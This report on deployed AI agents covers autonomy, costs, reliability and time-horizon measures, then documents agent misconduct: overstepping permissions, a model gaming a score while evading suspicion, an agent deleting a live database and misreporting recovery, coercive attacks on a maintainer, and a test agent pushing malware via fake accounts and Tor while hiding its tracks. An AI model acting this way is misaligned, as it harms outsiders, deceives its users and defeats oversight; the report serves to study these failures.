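# Safety, alignment and computational cost in deployed AI agents

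## What a deployed agent is and how much independence it gets

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Tools are functions in other software that the model can request by name. A language model alone takes in and produces text, but with tools it can search a database, edit a file, run a program or send an email. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a common short definition, a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and says the field has no agreed definition. The best-known agents write software, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Others answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork or compile market research. An agent's independence depends largely on how much it does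 before a person checks its work.

### The loop

Suppose an online shop's billing program fails an automatic invoice test. A developer asks a coding agent to find out why and fix it.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tools and enforces limits. It assembles the first context. A context is everything the model can read on a given turn, and this one contains standing instructions from the product's maker, a description of each available tool, and the developer's request. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token.

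On the first turn the model replies with a tool call, a request to run the tests. The call is only text, in a format that the harness recognises. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs the command and adds the output to the context. The output shows that an invoice that should total 107.00 came to 107.01. On the second turn the model reads everything so far, including the test output, and requests the file that computes totals. The code in that file rounds each line before adding the lines up, so on the third turn the model requests an edit that moves the rounding to the end. On the fourth turn it requests the tests again, and they pass. On the fifth turn it writes a short account of the repair without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

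The setup is much the same outside coding. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-support agents in a simulated computer-parts shop. Each model received a task and descriptions of its role and tools, and could make unlimited tool calls before giving its final answer.

The harness, not the model, acts on the billing program, so the natural place for a person to step in is between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The invoice repair would need up to three approvals, two for test runs and one for an edit.

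### Four questions about the same agent

People arguing over whether an agent is "ready" or "safe" often confuse four questions. Reliability is whether the agent can do the job and does so consistently. Alignment is how closely what it tries to do matches what the people it serves want and would accept. A misaligned agent could, for example, make the invoice test pass by deleting it. Security is whether outsiders can make the agent act against the people it serves. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger might plant a comment in the invoice code instructing AI tools to copy the customer database to an outside address. Cost is whether the repair justifies the tokens and developer time it takes.

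A good answer to one question does not settle the others. A capable agent that an attacker has redirected will do the attacker's work capably. It can also be hard to tell from an agent's behavior which question a failure concerns. In the test by Ritchie and colleagues, a customer identified herself by writing that the name under her account should be set to Sarah Kim, and OpenAI's GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the account name. The cause was a misreading, which better comprehension would fix, although it looked like overstepping. An agent that understood her and changed the name anyway would need a different fix.

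The first three questions get harder when no person supervises the agent between steps. Several models in the same test searched for graphics cards under the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled without the space. The search returned nothing, and the models reported that the shop did not carry the cards. An employee watching would probably have caught the mistake. With nobody watching, a wrong result stays in the context and the agent builds on it in later turns.

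Supervision helps with alignment because it lets users enforce limits they didn't write down. A developer who asks for a bug fix is unlikely to add "and do not delete the test", but can refuse the deletion if they see it coming. An unattended agent has to infer that limit. Supervision also helps with security. If an agent asks to upload the customer database while fixing a rounding error, the developer has good reason to stop it, but will only know to do so if they read the request.

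Cost pulls the other way. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of products from the AI search company Perplexity, sets out the economics in a simple model. A task of *s* steps costs *f* + *m* × *s*, where *f* is the fixed cost of handing the task over and checking the result, and *m* is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher *f* than a chatbot, because the user must specify the job properly and review a larger product, but a lower *m*. The agent becomes the cheaper choice above this number of steps:

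*s*\* = (*f*<sub>agent</sub> − *f*<sub>chatbot</sub>) / (*m*<sub>chatbot</sub> − *m*<sub>agent</sub>)

Human approvals raise this threshold. In an invented example, handing over the task and checking the result take 20 minutes with the agent and 2 with the chatbot, while each step takes the user half a minute with the agent and 3 minutes with the chatbot. The agent then saves time after about 7 steps. If each of the agent's steps also needs a minute of human approval, the threshold rises to 12. The formula omits failed runs, which still use tokens and take someone's time to discover.

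### What production teams allowed in 2025

In 2025 most companies gave their agents little independence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. The paper calls both kinds of system deployed.

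Sixty of the 86 answered the question about steps. In 68% of those systems, the agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than 5. (The paper's abstract gives the first limit as "at most 10", but the body gives it as fewer than 10.) Respondents may not have counted each turn of the loop as a step, but even the small invoice repair, with its four tool calls and closing reply, is close to the 5-step limit.

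Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works autonomously within each stage but cannot change their order. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it did so only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can access.

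The interviewed teams said they limited their agents' steps because of the complexity of the problems, the unpredictability of the model's planning, and delay. Delay is unlikely to be the main reason in most cases, since 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Reliability was the top development challenge. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and scalability, was the first priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewed teams gave security less priority than correctness. Teams whose agents assisted doctors or senior engineers considered running costs negligible, but costs are more likely to be negligible when an agent stops after a few steps.

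The sample behind these percentages was far from random. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers distributed the survey through Berkeley events, a meetup and social media. Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers behind each percentage varies. Even if the sample had been random, 60 answers would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the research literature, classes the study as first-hand accounts rather than a production experiment. Pan and colleagues also advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. Their interviewees were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since superseded.

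Researchers disagree about whether the short limits reflected what the models could do. In December 2025 the best model in the simulated shop, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks it had to do alone, and Ritchie and colleagues took the step limits as a sign of gaps in capability. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited the longest stretches of unattended work, which had lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, and a time horizon of nearly five hours for its Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. But Anthropic acknowledged that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs, and the company has a commercial interest because it sells the agents in question. The interviews suggest a position between these two,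 in which teams knew that their agents could do more but gave up some of that capability because they could not depend on it.

### Longer unattended runs in 2026

Claude Code became more independent by default in 2026. Previously, it asked the user to approve actions step by step by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) described that default as safe but too full of interruptions for a user to start a large task and walk away. The post introduced auto mode, in which a separate model, called an action classifier, allows or blocks each proposed action in the user's place. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August, a week after Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change.

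By November the new default covered interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, where the harness blocks any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval beforehand. The developer with the broken invoice test would have seen up to three approval prompts in July and would now normally see none.

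Many users had already stopped approving each action, so the new default was a smaller step than it sounds. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The new default did not override users' own bypass settings, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch to auto mode. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, reported that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

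How long agents then work alone is harder to establish. In Anthropic's February figures, a turn runs from when Claude Code starts until it stops, and can include many passes through the loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures predate the August change.

Users have been asking agents to do bigger jobs. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request by May that would take a person more than eight hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues behind that post, reports that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. It also reports that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.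 A model estimated the task lengths from transcripts, and OpenAI calls these estimates directional. They measure what people asked for, which may differ from what the agents delivered.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from using agents in its own research. The agents finished, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks delegated to them. More than half still needed a person, even though OpenAI has a strong incentive to automate this work. The agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but only a quarter of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

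An agent can also finish a task alone without doing it well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reviewed literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, while people supplied credentials and fixed faults in the set-up. Human experts then criticised the papers for dense, heavily hedged writing and for small, poorly justified training datasets.

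### Outside software

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Across all fields, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately, without access to any review that happened afterwards.

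People use Perplexity's general-purpose agent, Computer, for many kinds of office work. Software and IT was the largest field between February and May 2026 but accounted for only 13.8% of queries, with the rest spread over finance, marketing, health care, law, education and other fields. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* compares 10,000 Computer sessions with sessions in which the same users had put nearly the same opening question to Perplexity's search product. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, with a median of 9 minutes, compared with an average of 33 seconds for search.

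The 26-minute average covers a whole session, which contained 5.3 user queries on average, so the agent worked for about five minutes per query. The sample also excluded Computer sessions that only looked things up, which raises the average. The agent paused for the user at least once in 38% of sessions, most often for approval. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, about the same rate as for search. The low stop rate could mean that users trusted the agent, as the study concludes, or that they had gone off to do something else. Perplexity co-wrote the study. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* calls the matching of questions sound but notes that it cannot remove the authors' interest in the outcome.

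Spending data suggest less independence than the vendors' figures do. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined when businesses in the records of Ramp, a corporate-card company, use AI tokens. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14% of the week's tokens on Sunday. Sunday's actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

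The data are better evidence that people start agents' runs than that they supervise them. One reader objected that customers' requests also arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that closed every ticket without human involvement would show the same weekly pattern. A three-hour run that an employee starts on a Tuesday and never checks would also fit the pattern. To distinguish starting from supervising, one would need a record of who started each session and who acted on its output, as the same reader suggested.

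## How errors accumulate over a long run

Each step an agent takes without supervision is another chance to go wrong, so an agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail most long tasks. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, no step affects any other, and one failure makes the whole run fail. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

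If *p*, the chance that each step succeeds, is 99%, the five-turn invoice repair would succeed 95% of the time, but a 100-step run would succeed only 37% of the time. For the 100-step run to succeed 99% of the time, *p* would have to be about 99.99% (the hundredth root of 0.99), which allows one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a person would need for them. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive isotope decays:

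success = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. One rationale, in the version of the paper that Forethought published, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If every step takes a human the same amount of time, the half-life formula is *p*<sup>*n*</sup> in different units.

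### METR's time horizons

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures *h*, mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

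*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

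With a horizon of 27 hours, the half-life formula implies 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain because few people have been timed on such long tasks. In METR's (2026) January task suite, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR later warned that the suite's measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

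The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ widely in how long they take on the same task, and a systematic error as large as that variation would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind the 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

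### Testing the constant failure rate

METR's horizons at 80% success can be used to test the half-life formula, which assumes a constant failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, an older model, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than it would be with a constant failure rate.

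Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which allows the failure rate to change with task length. The formula gains one parameter, *k*:

success = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a *k* below 1, with most around 0.6, while the human professionals had a *k* of about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates at every length than older ones, but their *k* was barely different.

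For GPT-5, a *k* of 0.6 predicts 80% success at 21 minutes, much closer to METR's figure of 25 minutes. The table applies both versions to a 27-hour horizon. The last column is only an illustration because the estimates of *k* come from models released before 2026.

| Success rate | Task length if the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1) | Task length if it falls (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 hours | 110 hours |
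| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Agents are more likely to complete very long tasks than the half-life model suggests, but high reliability is harder to reach, by an unknown amount. METR's curve has a different shape and fits the data slightly better, but the 99% horizons from the two curves can differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the version with *k* because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

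One reason the failure rate might fall is that agents repair some of their errors. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten. Then only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and a 100-step run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

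Failures also cluster in particular tasks. If an agent misunderstood half of its assignments, erred on 2% of steps in those, and made no errors in the others, it would average 99% per step. It would complete 57% of its 100-step runs, compared with 37% if every step had the same 1% chance of error. Across many tasks, this clustering looks like a failure rate that falls during a run, even if the agent never becomes more dependable, because it keeps succeeding on the tasks that suit it, however long they are. The fitted curves use only task length and whether the attempt succeeded, so they can't distinguish between good error recovery and a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

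Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. After a failed search like the one for "Vortex Labs", an agent may recommend a substitute product or cancel an order. If agents failed mainly in this way, the failure rate would rise with the length of the run and *k* would be above 1. The estimates below 1 suggest that such chains of mistakes are not the main cause of failure on METR's tasks, though they could still ruin individual runs.

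Human time may also be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, an agent with a long horizon would fail about 15 times as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute tasks. The result also means that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

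### What task length means for unattended work

The 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people or agents could easily divide them up and work in parallel.

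METR compares agents with human testers it likens to new hires or freelancers, who have less context than an employee who knows the codebase. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

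Workplace success rates appear to be lower than time horizons imply. For a three-hour task, a 27-hour horizon implies 93% success with a constant failure rate and 83% with a *k* of 0.6. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers delegated to them. The gap can't be measured exactly because the models and the ways of estimating task length differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long in METR's terms as inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as inside Google. But he based the horizons in METR's terms on the models' scores on a general capability index, not on runs of METR's tasks.

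Agents are particularly weak at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

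Task length is therefore useful for comparing models and tracking their progress. A company deciding whether to run an agent unsupervised needs to know how often the agent succeeds on the company's own tasks and whether it will succeed again on the same task.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Researchers use two measures to see whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. (This *k* is a number of attempts and has nothing to do with the *k* in Ord's formula.) If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

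pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time. Pass@*k* measures the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which suits a developer who can try several fixes and keep the one that passes the tests. For a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day with nobody checking, the better measure is pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* tries succeed.

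Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how many tasks they solve at least once in five attempts and how many they solve every time. An agent with even odds on every task solves 97% at least once and 3% all five times. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both figures are 50%. GPT-5 was between these extremes on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had even odds on the tasks with mixed results, it would solve 66% of all the tasks at least once in five attempts and 34% every time. Retrying would help less than it would if attempts were independent, but a company could test the agent to find out which jobs it always gets right.

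A later model showed a wider gap between occasional and reliable success on longer tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest measurements. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of every task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and reasoning tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They measured consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>,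 where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The measure has to be read alongside accuracy because an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect score.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their token and compute use varied widely, especially on GAIA.

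Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict one's own failures into a single score. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many remained sensitive to how the instructions were worded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than before. On GAIA, though, stated confidence had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an agent could not be relied on to send its doubtful cases to a person.

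These results cover two benchmarks, each run with one harness. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the most capable.

### Irreversible steps

These formulas treat all failures alike, but in practice it matters whether the agent can try again. If the agent's edit to the invoice code is wrong, the test fails, and the agent can restore the file and make another edit. A step that fails 10% of the time will succeed 99.9% of the time within three independent tries, provided the agent notices each failure. The extra tries use tokens but do no other harm.

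Retrying is safe only if the failed attempt changed nothing that matters. When a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through, so a second request could charge the customer twice. Retrying also can't undo some errors. If an agent emails customers incorrect invoices because of a rounding error in its code, it can fix the code but can't recall the invoices.

When errors are irreversible, the average success rate matters less than the chance of any error over many runs. If one run in 1,000 sends money to the wrong account and a company makes 1,000 runs a month, then each month it has a 63% chance of making at least one such payment. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their combined reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still average well.

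The researchers scored safety separately on τ-bench, where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and used a language model to judge violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. If a person reviews a refund before it goes out, they can correct the error. The researchers therefore think that an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right, but fails unpredictably, may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own.

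## How agents come to do things their users did not want

An agent can work competently towards its user's goal and still do something the user would not have allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action affects, act on a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. The post adapts its examples from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehavior inside the company.

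### Vague instructions and honest mistakes

One user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, and developers usually keep some on their own machine and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The request did not say where the branches were, and the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Deleting branches on the server could destroy other people's work.

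Another user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. The user knew which job they meant but didn't specify it, so the agent guessed which one to delete.

An honest mistake starts from a wrong belief about the system the agent is working on. In Anthropic's examples, an agent believes that a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch is its own. Suppose the developer from the invoice example clearly asks an agent to empty the test database. Trying to follow the request, the agent empties a database that has "test" in its name but that the finance department uses every day.

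An agent could clarify most vague instructions by asking a question, provided it notices that something is missing. Asking helps less with honest mistakes, because an agent that is sure it has found the test database has no reason to ask. Clear labels on shared resources would do more to prevent these mistakes, as would withholding access to other databases, such as the finance department's.

### Overeager actions

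An overeager action is a step taken to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. The agent understands the goal and often the situation too. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error partway through a task. It searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens, the strings of characters that let software log in to a service, without asking for permission. Someone may have issued those tokens for a different purpose. Another agent tried to release software, failed an automatic check and tried again with an option that skips the check.

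Anthropic described similar cases when it made auto mode the default in August. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's action classifier blocked both actions.

Most of these actions began with an obstacle. A login error can mean that something is broken or that the agent is not supposed to go any further, and the agent acted as if something was broken. Anthropic says such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning behind them. Users want an agent to keep trying when a file is missing, but not when it lacks permission.

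The categories overlap. Anthropic classes the deletion of the branches as overeager behaviour, although it also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction. For preventing damage, the agent's motive matters less than whether the user authorised that particular action. Authorisation is also easier to establish than motive from the session record.

### Gaming the measure of success

Many tasks come with a measure of success, such as tests that must pass or a score to raise. An agent can satisfy the measure without doing the work, for example by deleting a test that fails.

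*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of the safety document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a development version of the model that ran too broad a database query and accidentally saw answers it was not allowed to use. It submitted the leaked value anyway, but widened the margin of error so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". At the time, the model showed patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion. The final version did not show this behavior in testing.

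An overeager agent usually delivers the result the user wanted, but by means the user would have refused. When an agent games a test or score, the user gets something that only looks like that result. Gaming is also harder to notice, because the user would normally rely on the same test or score to judge the work.

### Damage in real deployments

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but by Lemkin's public account he recovered the data that way. The freeze was only text in the agent's context, and the agent still had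 the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

In the 2026 MJ Rathbun incident, an autonomous agent running on the software OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him, which Anthropic describes as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Unlike damage to a database, this harm to a person can't be reversed with a rollback, because people have already read the attack.

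In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, averting some of the largest potential losses.

It is hard to say how often ordinary sessions go this wrong. Anthropic re-examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user had not explicitly asked for. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so these rates do not apply to all sessions. They also rely on grading by a model.

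### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The most thoroughly studied case happened during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses simulated networks to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times in total on two such networks, asking each agent to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

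In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the worst run began. After failing to solve the challenge within the rules, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might be downloading and chose one whose developers had no connection to the test. It then used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to help get past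 GitHub's sign-up checks.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the submission. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

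The unsanctioned activity went on from 25 to 28 July, when a general security alert about Tor traffic exposed it. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The institute concluded that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. Mistakes in the set-up contributed, because in a number of runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution and made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The testers had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because they had not thought it necessary for models with alignment training. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

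### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had good reason to think they were part of the simulation, the incident would be an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute by replaying the run with simulated tools and no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

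When the record of earlier turns grows too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

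After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run reached the point of harm.

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The ban worked far better than the facts alone, though with so few runs the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. A user would normally put such a ban in the instructions, where a model might take more notice of it. An agent may still need an explicit limit even if it can state the relevant facts when asked.

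Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. One possible explanation is that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the researchers didn't have the training details needed to test this.

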